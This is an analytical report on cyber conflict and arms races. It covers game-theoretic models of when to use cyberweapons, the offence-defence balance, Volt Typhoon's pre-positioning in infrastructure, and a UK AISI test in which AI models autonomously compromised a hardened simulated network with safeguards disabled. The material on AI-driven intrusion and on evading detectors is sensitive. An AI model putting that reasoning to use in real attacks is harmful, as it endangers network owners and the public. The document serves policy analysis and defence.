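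No cyber attack has come close to destroying 40 per cent of an army. How much one could disable depends on how far the victim relies on its networks, and *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (Schneider, 2016) examines that reliance. An old Soviet SA-3 air-defence missile with an analogue radar has an advertised 0.5 chance of hitting its target, and a digital upgrade raises that to between 0.72 and 0.99. But the upgraded radar takes data from a network, which gives an enemy a way to attack it. Crews who have trained only on the digital version may also fail to notice when it shows them false information.

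Schneider argued that the stronger side's dependence on its networks gives both sides a reason to strike first. The weaker side can't win unless it disables those networks at the start, and the stronger side can't fight well without them, so it wants to destroy whatever threatens them. Oil similarly made modern navies both powerful and dependent on supply, and the American oil embargo weighed heavily in Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor.

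A state can reduce this danger without its rival's agreement. Schneider recommended keeping manual backups, training crews to work without data links, and planning campaigns that can continue if the network fails. These measures cost money and make the military somewhat less efficient. In Schelling's terms, they lower the rival's Q without raising the state's own.

### When to use a weapon that expires

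Cyberweapons can become useless at any time, which seems to favour using them early. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) works out when a state should use one and when it should wait. It defines two properties of a weapon. Persistence (P) is the chance that the weapon will still work next year if its owner does not use it now, and stealth (S) is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner does.

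Each year brings a situation with certain stakes, and the owner knows today's stakes but only the odds of future ones. The best policy is to set a threshold, T, and use the weapon whenever the stakes reach it. The weapon's value, V, is then:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

Pr(s ≥ T) is the chance that a year's stakes, s, reach the threshold, T. G(T) is the average gain when they do, and w is the weight on the future, here 0.9.

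In Axelrod and Iliev's example, a die roll sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6. Suppose P, the chance that an unused weapon still works next year, is 0.8, and S, the chance that a used one does, is 0.4. The owner then does best to use the weapon whenever the stakes are 3 or more. That happens in two years out of three, with an average gain of 4.5, and V, the weapon's expected value, is about 5.8. Waiting for a 6 would cut V to 2.9. If P is only 0.1 and S is 0.05, the owner should use the weapon whatever the stakes, because it will probably be useless next year anyway.

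A state has reason to wait if its weapon is highly persistent, meaning it is likely to remain usable if held back, or if very high stakes arise only rarely. High stealth is a reason to use the weapon now, since a stealthy weapon can be used again.

Axelrod and Iliev applied this to four cases. Stuxnet probably had low persistence, because it relied on four zero-days and fixing one might have disabled it. It had good stealth, since it changed the centrifuges' speed in short bursts, hid the changes from the control panel, and escaped detection for 17 months. The stakes were also high, so the rule called for early use. Iran's attack on Saudi Aramco was conspicuous, and the company cleaned up within days, but Iran badly wanted to show that it could hit back. Chinese industrial espionage continues even when the stakes are low, because many victims are slow to notice intruders or install fixes.

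In the fourth case, China seems to have made a mistake. In 2010 it halted exports of rare earths, minerals that electronics makers need, after Japan detained a Chinese trawler captain. China supplied 97 per cent of the world's exports, which might have let it put pressure on others for years. It got the captain back, but other countries then invested in their own mines.

These fits are weak evidence for the model, because Axelrod and Iliev estimated the stakes, stealth and persistence after the event. Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, proposed an alternative with fewer hard-to-measure quantities. Neither objection affects the rule's simplest consequence. When more people look for flaws, persistence falls, so owners use their weapons sooner and at lower stakes, and each weapon is worth less. AI that finds flaws quickly should have the same effect.

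### Waiting inside the power grid

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that Microsoft identified publicly in 2023, is an example of an attacker that gains access and waits. In February 2024 American agencies, including the NSA and the FBI, reported that the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had been inside some of them for at least five years. The agencies judged that it wanted to be able to disrupt these organisations' machinery in a crisis or war, partly because its choice of targets made little sense for ordinary spying. China denies involvement.

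The group mostly logged in with stolen passwords and used administrative tools already on the machines. Patching alone does not remove an intruder who has a valid password, so this kind of access can have high persistence. But it has almost no stealth once the intruder uses it to cause a blackout, because operators everywhere would then start looking for intruders.

Suppose that such access has a P of 0.95 and an S of 0, and that a year's stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 100, where 100 represents a war over Taiwan. (The yearly chance of a real war would be much lower than one in six, but the pattern is the same.) The owner does best to wait for the war, which makes the access worth 58, compared with 45 if the owner would also use it at 16. We would therefore expect years of quiet even from a state that plans to use its access.

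If the defenders start searching hard and P falls to 0.3, the access is worth only 24, so the rival has much less reason to seek it. But the best threshold drops from 100 to 8, so the rival would now use any access it still has in a much smaller crisis. A defender can limit this danger by removing intruders before announcing the search. In December 2023 the FBI, acting under a court order, deleted malware from hundreds of American routers that Volt Typhoon had used to disguise its traffic, and told the public the following month.

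### War games with a nuclear opponent

Leaders so rarely face the choice to strike first that it is hard to study what they would do. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, asked 580 people in 115 teams to act as cabinets of an imaginary nuclear power. In the first scenario, a neighbour of equal strength stirred up a revolt and took over a border region. In the second, it invaded and prepared its nuclear forces.

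The researchers assigned each team at random to one of four groups. The first group had an exploit that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons, for an unknown length of time. The second learned that the neighbour had the same exploit against them. The third was in both situations, and the fourth was in neither.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
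|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and weakness | 38% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

The danger came from teams that believed they had an advantage, rather than from those with the most reason to fear an attack. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of the teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92 per cent of those with both an exploit and a weakness. Many teams combined the exploit with plans for air strikes or special forces raids on the neighbour's nuclear weapons. None of the teams with only a weakness used nuclear weapons, and many of their players said the weakness had made them more cautious.

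These results fit Kanniainen's account of pre-emption better than Schelling's. They also count against half of Schneider's earlier argument, the claim that exposure would push a state to attack. But exposure did lead some teams to hand launch authority to junior commanders or automatic systems, so that a cyber attack could not prevent retaliation. That makes an accidental launch more likely.

Players were also too confident in cyber attacks. Over 30 per cent of the teams that had no exploit still included one in their plans for the second scenario. The description of the exploit contained the same warnings about uncertainty as the description of the weakness, but players took the warnings seriously only when they were the ones at risk. Officials who think like this will pay for exploits even if those exploits would work poorly.

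The nuclear results come from small groups of about 29 teams each, so 21 per cent is at most about six teams. The teams faced no live opponent, and only 15 per cent of players described themselves as cyber experts. The exploit was also deliberately stronger than any that a state is likely to have, so the game shows how people respond to a decisive cyberweapon but is not evidence that one exists.

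### Opening attacks in real wars

Wars so far show little sign that the side that moves first in cyberspace gains from it. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before its ground invasion of Ukraine, Russia attacked the satellite company Viasat and disabled tens of thousands of modems. Ukrainian forces used the service, and a senior Ukrainian official described a serious loss of communications at the start of the war. Russian hackers also wiped data from Ukrainian government computers. But Ukrainians switched to other channels, and Russia did not take Kyiv. The Viasat attack also cut off remote monitoring of thousands of wind turbines in Germany.

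David Cattler and Daniel Black argued in *The Myth of the Missing Cyberwar* (2022) that outsiders had underrated this campaign, and that Russia had coordinated its cyber operations to give its troops an early advantage. They may be right, but the advantage was brief. The war is also hard to reconcile with the view that states are saving their best cyber weapons for higher stakes, because Russia was trying to seize a neighbouring capital and had been breaking into Ukrainian networks for years.

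Later conflicts have added little evidence of decisive effects. In May 2025, during four days of fighting between India and Pakistan, social media posts falsely claimed that Pakistani hackers had shut down 70 per cent of India's power grid. The following month, Cyber Command supported the American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites (press coverage cited in Trinkunas and Lin 2026), but officials kept the details secret, and the bombs did the damage. The power cuts in Caracas during the American operation against Maduro in January 2026 are also weak evidence, because hacking may not have caused them.

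The most plausible successes were brief and supported a conventional attack. In 2007 Israeli aircraft crossed Syria without a response from its air defences, perhaps because a cyber attack had shut them down. An army trying to win a war would need that kind of help for much longer than the one night an air raid takes.

Healey (2025), in *Is Cyber Revolutionary or Barely Relevant in Modern Warfare?*, accepts that cyber operations have so far fallen short of their revolutionary promise, but doubts that this settles the question, because the digital age is only decades old. Armies are also becoming more dependent on networks, which by Schneider's argument would make an opening attack more useful than it was in 2022. Still, the wartime record gives a government little reason to think it must attack first or lose.

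### Reaching a technology first

Sutton's argument about "first movers" in AI concerned a race for a technology, and the best-known model of such a race is about AI in general. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the care the team took. If the AI is not safe, it causes a disaster for everyone.

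The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. "Enmity" is 0 if a team would be equally happy whether it or its rival succeeded, and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's level of care can equal its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the enmity 0.5. The leader then takes care of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The follower could overtake only by cutting its own care below 0.2, which would give it less than a 20 per cent chance of a safe win. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, to the follower, so it has no reason to try to overtake. If the leader took any more care, the follower would have a reason. With a lead of 0.5 and the same enmity, the leader could be completely careful, but with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the chance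 of disaster would be 80 per cent.

Knowing more about the rival can make the race more dangerous. Suppose the enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a care level of 0.5, and disaster follows half the time. If both know both capabilities, the average risk of disaster is 67 per cent, because teams that discover they are close take almost no care. Extra teams can also raise the risk.

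Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, modelled a race that could last many rounds, in which careless teams move faster but risk setbacks and punishment. When one team could achieve supremacy soon, teams that ignored safety won, and society was worse off. When supremacy was further off, the results depended on the risks, and in some conditions society did better if teams took more risks. Their work suggests that a government should ask how soon a side could achieve supremacy before it accepts that it must race.

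Cyber competition has no obvious end. A state with the best AI for finding flaws can, for a while, find some that its rival can't. That period is short if Chinese models really are only about 90 days behind American ones. Once the rival catches up, it can find the same flaws, and the leader has to improve its AI again to stay ahead. A state that uses the 90 days to get flaws fixed gains a more lasting advantage, because even a better Chinese model can't exploit a flaw that no longer exists.

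## Does attack have the advantage over defence, and is AI changing that?

The offence–defence balance is how much a defender must spend to offset each dollar an attacker spends. If one dollar of defence offsets ten dollars of attack, a state can scrap its cyberweapons, let a rival outspend it several times over, and stay safe. If the ratio is reversed, a state without cyberweapons has to hope that its rival holds back. In Jervis's four cases, a peaceful state can safely stop first only in the two where defence has the advantage. Sutton's claim that a purely defensive posture is no longer sufficient depends on the belief that defence lacks this advantage.

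### One way in, many steps to the target

The usual argument that attack has the advantage is that an intruder needs only one way in, while the defender has to close them all. If an organisation has 1,000 computers and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of being compromised this year, it has a 99 per cent chance of losing at least one. Attackers can also reuse the same tool against many victims, each of which pays for its own defence.

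The defender's odds improve once the intruder is inside. Getting from a receptionist's laptop to the controls of a power station takes many steps, and the defender needs to notice only one of them. If there are ten steps and the defender has a 10 per cent chance of noticing each, the intruder reaches the end unnoticed about a third of the time. If the chance of noticing each step is 30 per cent, that falls to about 3 per cent. Defenders can also share costs, since one patch protects every customer who installs it.

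Rebecca Slayton, in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), argued that neither side has the advantage in general, because the balance depends on the skills, organisation and goals of the two sides in a particular contest. She compared what each side gains and spends. In her account, attackers have done well mainly because organisations manage their defences badly and because attackers often have simple goals, such as copying whatever data they can reach. Causing precise physical damage costs much more.

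Her test case was Stuxnet, which she estimated very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost the defenders. But each side probably valued its goal at around a hundred times what it spent, so cost probably mattered little to either government. Low defence costs also don't prove that a target is safe, since the attack still succeeded.

### What happens when both sides search harder

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked in 2019 how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. As Murphy and Stone summarise the answer in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), extra investment tends to help the attacker when both sides spend little and the defender when both spend a lot. An attacker can use any flaw that the defender has not found and fixed. When both sides search briefly, they seldom find the same flaws, so most of what the attacker finds still works.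 But a system that does not change has a finite number of flaws, and a defender who searches long enough will find nearly all of them.

In a simple example, a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender search it for the same length of time. In each month of searching, each side has a 10 per cent chance of finding any given flaw it hasn't already found. The defender immediately fixes every flaw it finds.

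| Months each side searches | Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker has, on average | Chance the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 7 | 52% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 22 | 90% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 44 | 99% | 0.1 | 9% |

If AI makes a month of searching as productive as ten months used to be, its effect depends on how long the two sides were already searching. The attacker's chance of success rises from 61 to 92 per cent if both were searching for one month, but falls from 94 per cent to less than 1 per cent if both were searching for seven.

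The defender loses its gains if it falls behind the attacker. An attacker who searches for 44 months is almost certain to have a working flaw against a defender who searches for seven. The defender also loses its gains if the flaws it finds are not fixed. If both sides search for 44 months but owners fail to install one patch in ten, the attacker's chance of having a working flaw rises from 9 per cent back to 68 per cent.

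How long attackers keep the advantage depends on the number of flaws as well. With 1,000 flaws instead of ten, the attacker would still be almost certain to have one after 44 months. Whether flaws are sparse or dense also determines how AI affects the rediscovery rate. Murphy and Stone add that real systems keep changing, and that new features, new employees and even fixes can introduce new weaknesses.

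### Record patching and a late rise in attacks

In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could make assumptions about cyber risk outdated "in months, not years". Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) linked the warning to concern that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea might soon catch up with American AI.

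The first clear change was in defence. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by late September software makers had issued patches at record rates since the warning, and no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. In October the Linux project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws. In early November experts still saw no matching rise in attackers' use of flaws, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

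Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), nevertheless argued in September that AI helps attackers more. AI systems do well on tasks with clear feedback, and attackers get it because an exploit either works or fails. A defender seldom knows whether a precaution has worked. Defenders also act on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business, while an attacker who fails can try again. A person therefore has to assess each defensive step and take responsibility for it, which slows the defender to human speed. Chismon suggested starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising intelligence for analysts, and judging each further step partly by how easily the organisation could reverse it.

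Later data support part of this. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers had started using security-testing programs that let AI agents run an attack. Artex, the tool the NCSC saw most, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both state-backed groups and criminals were using it.

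These attackers used no new weaknesses, and the agency thought ordinary good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks. The tools are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, though later versions may be quieter. The NCSC's count covers attacks that used AI, some of which may have replaced attacks that people would have carried out by hand. The count is good evidence that attackers have adopted AI, but weaker evidence that they are succeeding more often.

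The NCSC thinks that by 2028 China and Russia will routinely use AI in their cyber operations. It also thinks that by then a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure, in which criminals disable systems and demand payment, is highly likely to have used AI-powered malware. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient but not to change what they want.

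Yet the agency also says that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own their networks and can monitor them, alter them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. It adds that they will have to invest to realise that advantage. This is compatible with Chismon's argument, which concerned the period before defenders can rely on automated defence. Together the two judgements resemble Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, in which attackers gain first. No one at the NCSC has said how long that early period will last.

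### An AI attack on a hardened network

The best measurements of attacking skill come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It builds cyber ranges, the simulated networks described earlier, and has models attack them without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. On 1 December AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

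Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, runs software that looks for malicious programs, and has a dedicated machine for administrators' most sensitive work. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path planted by AISI. Each model started with a connection to the network but no password for it. To succeed, it had to obtain a scrambled copy of the research division's main administrator password, which would give it control of that division's Windows computers.

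| OpenAI model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last much longer. The two successful models formed and tested hypotheses about the services they faced, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges.

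Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists reasons to be cautious about the results. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit public use of the models for cyberattacks. No person or AI responded to the intrusion. One of Windows' protections was off for technical reasons, the network lacked patches issued since September, and a badly configured router gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. However, a larger budget or a skilled human partner could have improved the models' results.

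The NCSC responded the same day in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC cautioned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It thought the newest models could possibly, perhaps probably, compromise some British company networks, though defenders could probably detect the attacks. AISI's work suggests that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best models by four to six months. The NCSC therefore expects them to reach similar skill during 2027.

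Zero Energy had no one to notice the intruder, so it tested the "one way in" half of the argument but not the defender's chance to catch one of the later steps. It also doesn't settle the question of cost, because the attacker's $168 should be compared with the cost of closing the routes the models used, not with the five months of construction. A defender can run the same model against its own network for the same $168 and learn of those routes first. The British government has begun to do this. One project, planned as a four-week trial, grew into a search of live government networks that found hundreds of possible weaknesses, some of them critical. Officials then had to fix them, and Chismon says defenders are slow at that step.

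### When attackers' AI wears down the defender's

None of these tests pitted AI attackers against AI defenders. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models that contest with an equation for the odds of a break-in:

odds of a break-in = starting odds × attacker's boost ÷ defender's boost

If an attacker's odds of success start at 1 to 4, its chance is 20 per cent. Defensive AI that makes the defender four times as strong cuts that chance to 6 per cent. If the attacker then gets AI that doubles its own strength, the chance rises to 11 per cent.

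Bono's second effect is that attackers study the defences they face, and learn to evade a good detector or flood a good alarm system with false alarms. A boost of 4 is made up of 1 from the ordinary defences and 3 from the defender's AI. If attackers halve the AI's contribution, the boost falls to 2.5 and the chance of a break-in rises to 17 per cent. Bono calls this loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount. Because of it, attackers gain more from AI when the defender has more AI to weaken, so a purely defensive build-up can draw a response.

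Attackers and defenders need not keep responding to each other's investment forever. Bono proves that there is at most one equilibrium in which both invest, and that if there is no other equilibrium, they settle there wherever they start. The proof assumes that attackers' investment has diminishing returns and does not erode defensive AI too fast, so it does not cover a defence that one discovery could make useless.

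Bono's main result concerns organisations with many attack surfaces, meaning separate places where an attacker can try to get in, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. Before either side has invested, the effect of a unit of attacking AI relative to a unit of defensive AI is:

R = αN^ρ / [βs(1 + γ(N − 1))]

Here α is the strength of attackers' AI, β is the effectiveness of defensive AI, s is how much of the network the defender can monitor, and N is the number of surfaces. The exponent ρ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how thinly extra surfaces spread the staff and systems that handle warnings. γ measures how much a warning on one surface helps defend the others, as when a strange login to an email account prompts a check of the same person's laptop. Defence has the advantage when R is below 1. The table sets α to 1, β times s to 2, and ρ to 1, the worst case.

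| Number of surfaces | γ = 0 | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 2.4 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

Attackers gain in proportion to the number of surfaces when warnings aren't linked, but the number makes no difference when warnings are fully linked. This answers the "one way in" argument. Bono leaves out the cost of linking warnings (raising γ), which might be very expensive where old systems produce no usable warnings.

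Linking warnings between organisations would also help, because a campaign against fifty hospitals may be invisible to any one of them. Bono argues that organisations will share too little, since each bears the burden of sharing and gets only a small part of the benefit. Bono bases this on ordinary economic reasoning about public goods and does not derive it from the equations. Bono also expects attackers with a great deal to gain, such as states, to respond to linked warnings by switching to simpler methods rather than giving up. If an attacker has got in through a trusted supplier, linked warnings can limit only what happens next.

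### When testing and repair are enough

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, reach a more hopeful conclusion from different assumptions. They model the protection of AI systems against malicious inputs, but the logic applies to software flaws in general. Testing and repair eventually close every weakness in a fixed system if each remaining weakness has at least some minimum chance, ε, of turning up in each round of testing, each repair works, and later changes do not undo it. With N weaknesses at the start, the chance that any remain after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t.

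If a defender has a 5 per cent chance (ε) of finding each remaining weakness in a round, a system with 1,000 weaknesses needs 225 rounds for the defender to be 99 per cent sure that none is left. If AI raises ε to 50 per cent, 17 rounds are enough. The number of rounds rises slowly with the number of weaknesses, because each round removes a share of whatever remains. A system with a million weaknesses needs 360 rounds at 5 per cent.

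Defenders can find and close weaknesses much faster when each repair deals with a whole family of them. Majumdar and Chavan consider tests that each try one attack at random. If each repair closes only one attack, covering 100 attacks takes 519 tests on average. If the attacks fall into ten families of ten and each repair closes a family, it takes 29. Rewriting a badly designed component may therefore do more good than a long series of small patches.

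The guarantee weakens if the system keeps growing. Defenders still fix every weakness eventually, but at any moment there may be newer ones that nobody has found, and a patient attacker can look for those.

A second part of the paper asks when a defender can make attack not worth the trouble. The defender chooses how fast to find weaknesses and how fast to recover after a break-in. The attacker sees this and decides how hard to search. The attacker gives up if:

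rate of discovery × rate of repair ≥ (value of access × attacker's skill) ÷ attacker's cost

In the paper's main example, the discovery and repair rates both start at 1 and the right-hand side is 4. The attacker then breaks in on half of its opportunities, and doubling both rates deters it completely. If attacks cost one-eighth as much, the right-hand side rises to 32. In one such case, the defender's best policy is to spend only on repair, at a rate of 2.4. Most attempts still succeed, but the attacker's expected time inside is 0.30 units, compared with 0.79 if the defender could invest only in discovery.

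Majumdar and Chavan chose these numbers for illustration and did not fit them to real attacks. The attacker must also be able to see how good the defence is, and much of it is invisible from outside. Still, the condition suggests that defence may discourage a criminal gang but only delay an intelligence service. If a state values access a hundred times as much as the attacker in the example, the right-hand side is 400, and the defender would need to work twenty times faster at both tasks. Slayton's Stuxnet estimate implies that states sometimes value a target that highly.

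In Bono's model, attackers wear protection away over time, while Majumdar and Chavan assume it lasts. Each is right about some defences. Patches last, but a detector that recognises suspicious behaviour can lose its value as attackers learn to look normal. Since patches can't remove an intruder like Volt Typhoon, a defender still needs detectors and must keep paying to update them.

### Organisations that patch slowly

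Both papers describe a defender that makes sensible choices about its own security, but Murphy and Stone think most organisations do not fit that description. They distinguish "leading-edge" firms, which have strong security teams and can act on new research, from "trailing-edge" ones, which run old software, employ few security staff and install patches late. A British government survey found that only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying updates within two weeks and 40 per cent had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password.

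This neglect was often a reasonable risk. Breaking into a company used to take skilled people, and there were far more vulnerable companies than people able to attack them. If a criminal has a one in ten chance of getting $5,000 from a small firm, the attempt is worth at most $500. A skilled intruder's week costs more than that, but an AI run at about Zero Energy's $168 costs less. Attackers don't need the latest commercial models either. The NCSC says they are using cheap open models and illegal resellers of commercial ones.

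A record number of patches can make matters worse for these firms, because attackers can find the flaw each patch fixes by comparing the old code with the new. If attackers need 30 days to turn a patch into a working attack, a firm that installs patches after 14 days is never exposed to that attack, and one that takes 60 days is exposed for 30. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the two firms are exposed for 13 and 59 days with every patch, and there are many more patches. This is why the NCSC now asks organisations to patch systems connected to the internet within hours.

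A leading firm can use the same AI to find and fix flaws in its own code before release. The gap between such firms and others should therefore widen, as the NCSC predicted in May 2025. The agency's November report noted that even state-linked attackers often get in through flaws that already have patches.

The slow firm bears only part of the loss. When criminals shut down a hospital's supplier, patients suffer too, and the supplier's directors have little reason to consider that harm when they set the security budget. Murphy and Stone expect such firms to spend more only after they have been hurt. In autumn 2026 the British government announced that it would consult on making technology companies liable for breaches that insecure products cause, which would shift some of the cost to the companies that can prevent those breaches.

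### What a purely defensive state could expect

A state that invested only in defence would do best on the networks it runs itself, because it can test its ministries and armed forces with the strongest AI models and order repairs. Power, water and hospitals are harder to protect, because private companies or local bodies often run them and many lag behind in security. A rival preparing for war would choose these targets, so the state's safety would depend more on how quickly operators such as regional water companies install patches than on the skill of its national agency.

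A state's money would go furthest on three things that a cyber command does not usually provide. First, it could pay for slow organisations to update or replace old systems, which would help where Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is weakest. Second, it could run the shared detection that Bono expects organisations to provide too little of. Britain has set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that will begin by detecting and blocking attacks. Third, it could prepare to restore services quickly, which is the best use of money in Majumdar and Chavan's example when attacks are very cheap. The state could do all of this without a rival's consent and without threatening anyone.

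Some break-ins would still succeed, particularly those by states that badly want a particular target. According to a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, if both sides have similar AI tools, the advantage will come from what people can still add, such as insiders and knowledge of physical machinery. The Stuxnet attack depended on both.

The hardest problem for a state that disarms is that its best defensive tool can also attack. To find the routes into its own networks, it needs an AI model that can break into networks, and it could turn the same model on a rival within minutes. That gives it some insurance if the balance between attack and defence turns out worse than it hoped, but a rival that saw it buying such models could reasonably suspect that it had not disarmed.

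## How did states get out of earlier arms races?

States have tried to leave arms races over battleships, biological weapons, nuclear missiles and weapons that destroy satellites. Some stopped on their own and others by treaty, but Britain and Germany never agreed to end their battleship race. How much a state should give up to leave a race depends partly on the dangers of staying in it, the worst of which is war.

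### Do arms races lead to war?

In 1979 Michael Wallace compared 99 serious disputes between major powers. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that arose during an arms race (82 per cent) and only three of the other 71 (4 per cent). Other researchers soon doubted these figures. Paul Diehl could not reproduce Wallace's measure of an arms race, and many of the wars were parts of the two world wars, in which Wallace had counted each pair of warring countries separately. Using a different measure, Diehl found that war followed three of 13 disputes with an arms race (23 per cent) and nine of 73 without one (12 per cent), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

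Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tested competing measures of arms races on competing lists of disputes and found a link to war every time. In one comparison, 26 per cent of disputes during arms races became wars, against 8 per cent of the rest. Sample later found that the link among major powers held only before 1945, according to a review by Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou. The spread of nuclear weapons may explain the change, but so few major powers have fought each other since then that it is hard to tell.

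All of these studies looked only at disputes, so they could not detect an arms race that had prevented one. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals race and have ten disputes, three of which become wars. Another 100 pairs don't race and have 50 disputes, five of which become wars. A researcher who studied only the disputes would conclude that racing triples the risk of war, from 10 to 30 per cent, although the racing pairs fought fewer wars.

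Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, avoided this problem by identifying arms races among long-standing rivals from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. They found that races made both disputes and wars more likely, with no sign that races deterred anyone. Since hostility could cause both the arming and the fighting, they also used a statistical model that treats the start of a dispute and its growth into war as separate steps, and the result held.

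Nioutsikos and colleagues accept the association but doubt that researchers have identified why states armed. Greece and the Ottoman Empire are classed as rivals for a whole century, so that label doesn't show which of their build-ups were aimed at each other. In one clear case, the Ottomans ordered two modern battleships after losing to the Greek navy in the First Balkan War, and Greece placed orders of its own. The Ottoman ships were due first, so the Greek prime minister, Eleftherios Venizelos, seriously considered attacking before they arrived. Then the First World War began, and Britain seized the Ottoman ships for its own fleet.

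By contrast, *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) used data on 161 countries over 75 years and found that higher military spending did not raise the risk of conflict in the next few years. Ten years after a 12 per cent rise in spending, the risk was 2 per cent lower, a small effect that would reduce a 26 per cent chance of conflict to about 25.5 per cent. The risk fell by 3.6 per cent in democracies and rose by 0.8 per cent in autocracies.

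The two results are compatible, because Benmelech and Monteiro measured ordinary changes in spending, whether or not a rival was spending more too. Most of their conflicts were civil wars. For pairs of countries, they found that changes in spending had no significant effect on direct fighting. The risk fell only when they also counted indirect conflict, such as supporting the other side's enemies, and that result depends on just 61 conflicts.

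Historians also warn against stopping too soon. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* blames the Second World War on the failure of France, Britain and the United States to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) concludes that arms races do not reliably cause war, and that their effect depends on the rivalry, the offence–defence balance and whether each side is really responding to the other. On this evidence, a race between hostile states probably raises the risk of war, but most disputes during races end without war.

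### Britain and Germany build battleships

Germany started its naval race with Britain by passing navy laws in 1898 and 1900. *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker, 2015) reports that Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz planned to have two large warships for every three British ones. Such a fleet would have a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and Tirpitz hoped it would force Britain to accept Germany as an equal world power.

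In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made every earlier battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. Sandhaus points out in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that this wiped out Britain's existing lead. The History Learning Site lists eight ships of the new type for Britain and seven for Germany from 1906 to 1909. British newspapers and opposition politicians demanded eight more at once, and the government ordered them. For 1910 to 1914 the site lists 21 for Britain and ten for Germany.

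Winston Churchill, who took charge of the British navy in 1911, wanted to convince Germany that it could not catch up. He aimed to keep a lead of at least 60 per cent, according to the International Churchill Society (2015), and promised to build two ships for every one that Germany added to its published plans. He also proposed a "naval holiday", a year in which neither country would build battleships. Under the 1912 version, Germany would drop three ships and Britain five.

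Maurer (2015) recounts that Churchill publicly proposed a naval holiday, a pause in building warships, three times, and that the German government regarded the idea as nonsense. A pause would have kept the German navy in second place and left the country's shipyards without work. Tirpitz had also designed his naval laws to commit parliament to a fixed number of new ships each year, and a pause would have given parliament an opening to question whether it needed them. In return for slowing down, German leaders wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, which Britain refused to do.

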